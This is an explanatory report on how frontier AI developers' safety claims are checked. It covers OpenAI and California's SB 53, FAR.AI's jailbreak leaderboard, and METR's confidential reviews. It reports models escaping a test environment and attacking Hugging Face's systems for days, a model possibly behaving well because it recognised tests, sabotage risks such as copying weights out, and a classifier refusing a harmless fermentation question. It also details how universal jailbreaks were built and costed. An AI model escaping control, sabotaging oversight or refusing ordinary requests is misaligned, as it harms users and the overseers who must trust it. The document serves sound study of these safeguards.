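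The law specifies which subjects the framework must address, such as how the company assesses dangerous abilities and protects unreleased weights, but leaves most of the substance to the company. No provision described in the briefing requires misalignment safeguards for a model that is good at hacking. But if OpenAI promises them in its framework and then fails to apply them, it may be breaking the law, so the disagreement about two columns of a table also concerns a possible legal violation.

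The misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's framework also address two of the kinds of event that SB 53 covers, a model evading the control of its developer or user and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law is concerned with the risk that such events cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

SB 53 separately forbids large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance. OpenAI commented on its compliance when it told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". An investigator could therefore examine both whether OpenAI followed its framework and whether it described its conduct honestly. The long note in the system card probably helps OpenAI on the question of honesty, because OpenAI used it to disclose the weak monitoring, the missing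 tests and its own interpretation on the day of the release.

Other duties in the law could bring such a case to light. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees responsible for assessing risk would know what safeguards OpenAI had in place in February. The law bars developers from retaliating against these employees for reporting a violation and requires developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

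The California Attorney General enforces the law and can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Nolan reported that the total could reach millions of dollars, depending on the severity and duration of a breach. Gallagher considered this too little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. A $1 million fine would be proportionate to a $1 fine for a household with $730,000. An official finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law would presumably hurt the company more than the fine.

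Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. This rewards vague promises, which are hard to break. The law also has no procedure for checking compliance before a release, so the Attorney General would have to argue afterwards about what OpenAI's table meant.

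It may not even be clear which document the law binds a company to. Gallagher objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its detailed commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law does not enforce. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines loss of control in words close to SB 53's. If that document were the legally binding one, a breach of the Preparedness Framework might break OpenAI's promise without breaking the law. OpenAI's reported defence in February was about what the Preparedness Framework meant, not whether it was legally binding.

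### What happened after February

When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. This response does not show whether the office thought OpenAI had complied.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had classed as High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Johnston recalled OpenAI's defence from February and asked, "where are the safeguards now". His question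 is harder to answer than the original accusation, because a model that is High in cybersecurity and can attack another company for days seems to meet both of OpenAI's conditions. The July incident does not settle the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older and weaker model.

Some experts went further and argued that the models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording was also ambiguous here. One route to Critical requires a model to develop attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

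On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger protection of the kind the Midas Project had found missing. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described a monitoring system that examines a model's reasoning and tool use, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead at about 20%, a large share for a company that is always short of computing power. Because a model can do a lot of damage in half an hour, the alerts do not replace limits on what it can reach, which OpenAI also tightened.

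OpenAI now requires enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools. Under a rule like this, a model such as GPT-5.3-Codex would probably need monitoring even if no one had shown that it had long-range autonomy. OpenAI has moved towards the Midas Project's position in practice, without conceding that the old text required it.

OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In February it had promised that future versions would make the autonomy condition more explicit. Meanwhile it kept using the existing levels, and in its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it designated Astra as its first model at Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in the April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before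 any of its models reached that level.

In August, six months after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, the company asked California to add rules to the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

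## How do outside reviewers compare the developers' claims?

Outside reviewers have generally found Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims about misuse safeguards better supported than those of Google DeepMind and xAI. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI attacked all four companies' leading models in the same way, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up better than the other two companies'. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of protection against theft, so reviewers can only compare what the companies wrote about it.

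### Four claims in August 2025

Until May 2025, AI companies argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which makes Grok, had all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, so their argument for safety now depended on their safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman compared the four companies' arguments that month in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. His verdicts are more than a year old, and all four companies have since released newer models.

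On misuse, he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that they were robust, with Anthropic somewhat ahead. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but its report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think contained almost nothing about them. The company did not mention that the classifiers blocked harmful answers or how well they did so.

xAI wrote that it had deployed "filters" against biological and chemical weapons abuse, without explaining what the filters were. It added that even without them its models answered none of the harmful requests by default and 1% under a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman found this dubious, because the model did not refuse direct questions about making sarin. He allowed that xAI might have deliberately built narrow filters that worked.

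He used RAND's scale of security levels to compare protection against theft. He thought SL3 was the right level for the models of the time, because criminals might steal and publish the weights.

| Company | Its claim about theft in August 2025 | Stein-Perlman's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime and corporate espionage teams | Adequate if true, but the exclusion of many insiders makes it dubious |
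| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no attackers named | Probably slightly above SL2 (a guess) |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | Credible, but too low |
| xAI | Enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible |

The strongest claims in this table are not the most believable. Google DeepMind promised little and gave no evidence, but Stein-Perlman believed it completely. xAI also gave no evidence, though it claimed more protection than most of the other companies.

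Stein-Perlman did not explain in detail why even Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence on misuse fell short of a full safety case, but two of his other remarks help explain it. He thought some companies' safeguards seemed adequate when switched on, but it was unclear to him whether they were always on. Anthropic's safeguards were off on its contractors' platforms at the time. He also noted that the companies avoided discussing what would happen if a state stole the model weights and they then spread. Ruling that out would require SL5 security, which he did not think even a safety-focused company should adopt alone.

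Stein-Perlman considered misuse by customers a smaller problem than theft or misaligned models, and much easier to solve, so some companies' weak showing on it was a bad sign for the harder problems. Only Anthropic said it wanted to protect later models from states. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. xAI said nothing about future security. To deal with misaligned models, it planned to measure how often its models lied in certain situations, then train or prompt them to be more honest. Stein-Perlman called this plan deeply confused, partly because it would miss a model that schemed subtly.

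### What the companies published afterwards

Stein-Perlman expected companies to abandon their expensive security plans. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy six months later confirmed his expectation, and the security claim he reviewed no longer exists in that form. The promise was hard to place on a common scale, since he had read Anthropic's old ASL-4 as roughly SL5, while GovAI read it as SL4. On misuse, both Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more, including the risk reports and accounts of government testing described in earlier sections.

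Google DeepMind and xAI have mainly expanded their policies, judging by the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, which uses evidence up to 3 June, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and the company's own use of its models, but found it unclear who inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement. They also found that xAI's thresholds were effectively non-binding, because the company had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

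Overall, the experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI an F. xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. For safety frameworks, the category closest to the disputes over safeguards, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. The experts wanted more measurable thresholds from each of the top three. They also recommended that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

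The index is a better guide to what companies promise and disclose than to whether their safeguards work. It includes some general safety benchmarks but has no separate indicator for the security of model weights. A few of its indicators have little to do with safeguards. For example, the mark for information sharing depends partly on whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025 and whether it answered the institute's survey. Google DeepMind answered and xAI did not, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It is fair to mark a company down for refusing to answer outsiders' questions, but a refusal doesn't show that its safeguards fail.

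### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI attacked the safeguards directly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes its tests of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June and the other three in the week of 13 July, so it attacked the version of Fable that had returned with a new cyber classifier after the government's withdrawal.

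The reviewers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests state a harmful aim. The other half are technical questions whose answers are dangerous whatever the reason for asking, so an attacker gains little by inventing an innocent one. Two outside specialists rated each technical question. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary industrial knowledge.

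FAR.AI then built 1,500 attacks from 67 components, most of which it had adapted from public sources. A computer combined the components at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain. It went on to 24, and then to all 72, only if it succeeded on at least half. This shortcut probably missed few jailbreaks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests would fail the first screen less than 3% of the time.

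An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, and about a third of those in biology. If the graders missed successes evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be recorded as working on about 69% and would not count. The totals for the weaker models are therefore probably too low. The check is less informative about the stronger models, because attacks rarely succeeded against the earlier Claude and GPT models in the sample.

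Timm and colleagues found two very different groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

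More than three quarters of the red-teamer's attacks on Grok, and nearly half of those on Gemini, were universal in some domain. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every attack, so the good results for Anthropic and OpenAI each hold for more than one release.

The results for Grok are hard to reconcile with xAI's 2025 report that its models answered 1% of harmful requests under a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 is a different model, and xAI may have used a weaker attack. Either way, a refusal rate means little without a description of how much effort went into getting past the safeguards.

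### Biology and everything else

Gemini and Grok were both much better protected in biology than in most other domains. Ten of the expert-guided attacks were universal in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode sponsored by Claude, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave said that developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and that safeguards take about a year to become ready for use. He also said that dangerous information is easier to separate from legitimate information in biology. In chemistry, for example, international conventions publish the names of chemical weapons, and the sensitive information about how to make them overlaps with legitimate chemistry.

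His first explanation seems more important, since the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in all five domains. It also suggests that Google and xAI know how to build stronger safeguards but have not yet applied them everywhere. xAI's weakness in chemistry is not new. Stein-Perlman noticed the answers about sarin two months before Barton-Cooper reported to the company. xAI had claimed from the beginning that its filters covered chemical weapons.

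Without a jailbreak, the models refused openly malicious requests almost every time. Once a jailbreak worked, they answered these requests almost as readily as the disguised technical ones. Gleave suggested that developers may not bother to defend against stated intent because an attacker can rephrase. He also thought such defenses were an easy improvement that some developers had missed, and that they will matter more in long projects, where it is harder for an attacker to hide their purpose.

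### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI's cost figure is an estimate of what an attacker with its toolkit would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search, not a market price. An attacker without the toolkit would first have to build something similar, while an experienced one would need far fewer attempts. The red-teamer's choices succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini.

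FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result. It says $58 is enough to develop an attack on Grok that works in every domain tested. According to the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Gleave recalled that the most widely effective jailbreak worked in four of the five domains. The announcement also gives a figure of $24 for Grok's cyber domain alone.

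Unlike the other figures, the one for the two strongest models is a minimum, because FAR.AI never found a jailbreak for them whose cost it could calculate. By a common rule of thumb, after a thousand failures in a row the true success rate could still be as high as three in a thousand. FAR.AI converted a statistical limit of this sort into a minimum cost, which its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives as $14,200. That is about 245 times the cost for Grok and 51 times the cost for Gemini. A longer search that also failed would raise the minimum even if the safeguards stayed the same, so the figure partly reflects how much FAR.AI searched.

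FAR.AI also used only fixed attacks, excluding methods that adjust to a model's responses, which cost much more to run. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore much better evidence that Gemini and Grok were weak than that Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were secure. At least one universal jailbreak for cyberattacks has worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to notes for the podcast episode, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

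Several other things that matter to a safety case are missing from the price:

- FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. It cited the finding by Anthropic's researchers that jailbreaks no longer weaken the newest models much.
- Its price does not include the risk that a developer closes the attacker's account. Gleave thinks bans are a weak deterrent for now because resellers make it cheap to get another account.
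- It scored only harmful requests, so a model lost nothing by refusing harmless ones. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model.

The last omission probably favours Anthropic, because the company had tuned Fable's classifiers so cautiously. But the omission seems unlikely to explain a difference between no universal jailbreaks and several hundred.

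### A minimum that two models missed

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably gets usable help with these weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already describe publicly and use in their products. FAR.AI presents a pass as weak evidence of security, and a failure as proof that better engineering could have prevented the jailbreaks.

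Reviewers can see that a company has less protection than its competitors without deciding how much is enough, which avoids the argument over what "sufficient" means. But this comparison does not show whether Google or xAI broke a promise, because Timm and colleagues did not compare their results with the companies' policies. Under those policies, the required safeguards depend on what each company has determined about its model.

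FAR.AI's earlier reports had also given Anthropic and OpenAI a chance to repair the kind of weakness it looks for, which may have improved their results in its ranking. Outside testing should lead to such repairs, but the two companies might do less well against an unfamiliar team. FAR.AI shared an unredacted report with frontier companies before publication so that they could correct errors, and it offers the same version to governments and established security researchers.

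Neither Google nor xAI appears to have responded publicly to the leaderboard. They could fairly object that nobody checked the jailbroken answers for accuracy, or that they had prioritized biology because it accounts for most of the danger. Anthropic made the second argument in 2025, but it was weaker by July 2026 because two competitors had protected the other domains too.

Google has argued more generally that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. The leaderboard gives each side some support. FAR.AI says that a known defence exists for every weakness it found, but that the strongest safeguards took more than a year to develop.

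Developers prioritize differently even when they see the same evidence. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer responded to what FAR.AI considered a severe universal jailbreak with "that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as an emergency. He did not name either company.

### Did the companies that disclosed more have stronger safeguards?

| Company | Evidence on misuse safeguards, August 2025 (Stein-Perlman) | Information-sharing grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Universal jailbreaks in 1,500 attacks, 2026 (FAR.AI) |
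|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Decent | B+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | Decent | B- | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Almost none | B- | 249 |
| xAI | Opaque and dubious | D | 448 |

The two companies that had published decent evidence in 2025 were the two whose models' safeguards held up in 2026. The sample is small, and even if publishing evidence and holding up were unrelated, the two groups would match by chance one time in six. But there are good reasons to expect a connection. A company needs to test its safeguards before it can report results, and it has more reason to publish good results than bad ones.

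General openness was a worse guide to how well a company's safeguards resisted jailbreaks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same grade for information sharing, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in one company's model and 249 in the other's. The grade covers matters such as public policy and incident reporting, and a company can be fairly open about these without revealing how its filters work.

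In an earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute, from winter 2025, the companies also differed in how much they wrote about dangerous abilities. It cites 12 pages on biological testing in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, five on biology and chemistry in OpenAI's for GPT-5, three in Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in xAI's for Grok 4. Page counts are a crude measure, and these pages cover what the models could do, not how well the safeguards worked. Still, the companies rank in the same order as in FAR.AI's results, except that FAR.AI's had a tie for first place.

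There is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between models, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Models' rankings can also vary greatly with the test used. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on that benchmark, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

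That is a different problem from refusing to help a user build a weapon, so it does not offset Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. But it makes it harder to argue that Google lacks the skill to defend a model. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks could hardly have tested.

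## Who can check a developer's claim, and what do they see?

A developer's own staff, government institutes and a few invited organisations can check parts of its claim, and all see more than the public does. They have mostly examined what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. No outsider appears to have published a check of whether a developer's defences against theft work as well as the developer says.

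The forms of checking in use in 2026 differ in how much the checker sees and how freely the checker can speak.

| Form of checking | Who does it | What they see | What they may publish | What follows if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Anyone | Policies, system cards, redacted risk reports | Anything | The developer can answer or ignore them |
| Full internal report | At least 200 Anthropic employees | The unredacted risk report | Safety concerns, but presumably not confidential details | They can report a breach of policy, which Anthropic must investigate |
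| Confidential review | An organisation the developer chooses | The unredacted report and answers to questions | A review, once the developer has checked it for secrets | The developer may revise its report, but its decision stands |
| Embedded evaluation | Six outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Their findings, with narrow redactions | They can say so publicly |
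| Government testing | US and UK institutes | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed | Some results, often without naming the model | Usually the developer decides, but the US government once forced a withdrawal |

### Published documents and the fuller versions behind them

Much of the criticism in earlier sections came from people who had only public documents. Greenblatt compared two versions of a footnote, and the Midas Project compared OpenAI's system card with its framework. Such comparisons can show that a company's documents don't match, but not whether a control works. GovAI thought the risk reports Anthropic introduced in February 2026 were valuable for transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

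Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and removes some passages from the public version. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. Readers therefore know that something is missing but usually can't tell how much it matters.

Employees can see more, but fewer of them now get the full report. Until July, Anthropic's policy was to give it to all staff with regular clearance. The policy now requires only that at least 200 employees receive it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information might be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer people able to notice when the public version is misleading. Employees can report a suspected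 breach anonymously. If Anthropic confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must tell its board but does not have to tell the public.

### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

The best public record of a confidential review is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage, for example by quietly undermining safety research or copying its own weights to an outside server. The review did not cover people stealing the weights or misusing the model.

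On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft of its report. The team asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions on 12 March, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic had answered.

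The private information sometimes reassured METR and sometimes worried it. Anthropic had scanned Claude's training environments for anything that might reward seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR accepted this and downgraded its objection. Anthropic also admitted to methodological problems in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was mildly reassuring, but the problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

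METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found parts of the argument weak. It thought the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. It also objected to Anthropic's evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three employees first said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do this. METR could not tell how much pressure the five had felt.

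A careful outsider could also have made the last objection, because Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in its system card. METR said the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. METR's expertise and freedom to ask questions seem to have mattered more here than the redacted text.

The review also came too late to affect the model's release. METR wrote that its confidence in its conclusion rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic changed its report in response to METR's criticism, but the process did not require it to change what it did with the model.

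METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information from the review. Anthropic used this power once, and METR reworded a minor point about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR accepted this because the process was still a pilot, but it wants future agreements to allow only redactions. A veto makes a favourable review less convincing, since an unfavourable one might never have appeared. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have wondered why if none had been published.

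The review contains very little about the security of the weights. METR's list of evidence includes Anthropic's documents, its answers and several tests of the model, but no test of the company's defences. Anthropic had written that access to assets such as model weights was protected from "some forms of insider risk". METR mostly agreed, but added that Claude could probably look for weaknesses in more places than any single employee. METR dropped this point after Anthropic's revision. This exchange does not help settle whether Anthropic was protected against its own engineers or its hosts' technicians.

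METR's other published reviews have a similar focus. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. SecureBio, which tests biological risks, has done the work most relevant to the dispute over misuse. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next.

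### A case where the missing text mattered

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave noticeably different impressions of how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speedup plausibly exceeded two.

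METR saw the private figures and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, but readers could not have known whether the true figure was 1.2 or 1.97.

A factor of two also matters under Anthropic's policy, where one way for a model to reach the threshold at which outside review can become mandatory is for the rate of AI progress to double, with automated research as a plausible cause. Doubling the speed of research would not necessarily have crossed that threshold, because progress might not have sped up as much. But readers had good reason to want to know how close Anthropic was.

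Although this example concerns research speed rather than safeguards, it is the clearest public evidence that a reviewer with private access can correct an impression given by a developer's public report. Brinsa objected that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence behind it, a limitation of every confidential review.

### When Anthropic must seek an outside review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy. The Trust can also request a review even if these conditions aren't met.

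Under these conditions, a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon does not trigger a review, however little Anthropic publishes about its safeguards. That situation caused most of the disputes. Anthropic publicly estimated in August that its research speedup was less than twofold, so the reviews up to then appear to have been voluntary.

When a review is compulsory, it covers security. Anthropic must describe its security measures in each risk report and discuss how effective they are, and every section must go to at least one outside reviewer. Anthropic may redact the reviewer's copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not just because a passage is sensitive. The reviewer must also say whether the redactions in the public version are justified.

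But the reviewer checks what Anthropic has written about its security, and the policy does not require anyone to inspect the controls or try to break in. Reviewers must have experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, but not necessarily in computer security. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers according to their expertise, so a security firm could review the chapter on security. A compulsory review might have answered Habryka's question about cloud hosts, depending largely on which reviewers Anthropic chose and which follow-up questions it agreed to answer.

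Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. It restricts only the publication of confidential information, which is an improvement on the veto it held in March. The reviewer cannot stop a release, though. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate, and the board and the Trust must also approve if Anthropic's case depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too.

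The policy separately requires an outside party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer could find that a risk report came out late or that the Trust never approved a reviewer, but would not assess whether the safeguards are strong enough, because the policy limits the check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### Tests by government institutes

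Government institutes can attack the safeguards themselves, which a reader of a risk report cannot do. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the predecessors of today's CAISI and UK AI Security Institute, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Each ran its own tests of the model's biological, cyber and software abilities, and of how well its safeguards worked. The tests did not cover protection of the model's weights. The institutes published a detailed technical report four weeks after the release.

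The public has learned less from some of the institutes' later work. UK AISI's tests of GPT-5, for example, are known mostly through OpenAI. An institute that depends on a developer's cooperation may have to accept limits on what it publishes or risk losing access.

A government also has powers over a developer that no private reviewer has. But when the US government used them against Claude Fable 5, it gave the public almost no evidence.

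### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but has no systematic way to verify that they do. The section on GPT-5.3-Codex describes the law's duties and penalties. Unless an incident or a whistleblower reveals a problem, the state may be unable to tell a developer with weak security from one with strong security. California also has a registry of auditors, which can make it easier to find a qualified auditor but does not by itself require a developer to hire one.

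Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The first will come more than two and a half years after Anthropic declared that it met ASL-3. Yearly audits are also slow compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the ten weeks to 9 November 2026. An auditor could check company-wide controls on the weights at any time, but classifier guards may change with each release, so a good result in January might be weak evidence about the guards in use by June.

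An audit also needs a definite standard. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy no longer names the attackers the company must stop, so an auditor with records of the 2025 controls could check whether the controls had weakened but would have no stated test of whether they were adequate.

### The pledges of September 2026

Developers promised more outside scrutiny before any law required it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to arrange independent evaluations, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported.

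Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators could watch a model during training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Accenture's work will include testing safeguards against misuse. Anthropic did not list protection against theft among the tasks, although verifying its commitments could include that. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

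Accenture's independence is doubtful. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions included having no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Accenture seems to fail this test, because it had agreed to form a group of 30,000 people trained on Claude and sells a security product that runs on the model, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* noted. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluations, though it thinks a shared fund or governments should eventually pay.

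METR comes closer to meeting the conditions. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some ties are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people most able to find a flaw in a safety argument often know the people who wrote it.

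On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR did not have this freedom to publish in March. The terms followed a disagreement in which Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

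Most evaluators will have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval but see less than METR does. Those in the lowest tier need approval to publish, including SecureBio, the outside group reviewing Anthropic's case on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader rights after the review.

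Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel is imperfect. Banks do not choose their regulators, which can order them to change, whereas Anthropic chose METR, whose main power is to publish.

### How much secrecy does security need?

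Developers keep security details private because a description of the defences can help a thief get around them. For this reason, Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 controls only at a high level in October 2024. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) repeated that some safety information could help malicious actors, and added that some was commercially sensitive.

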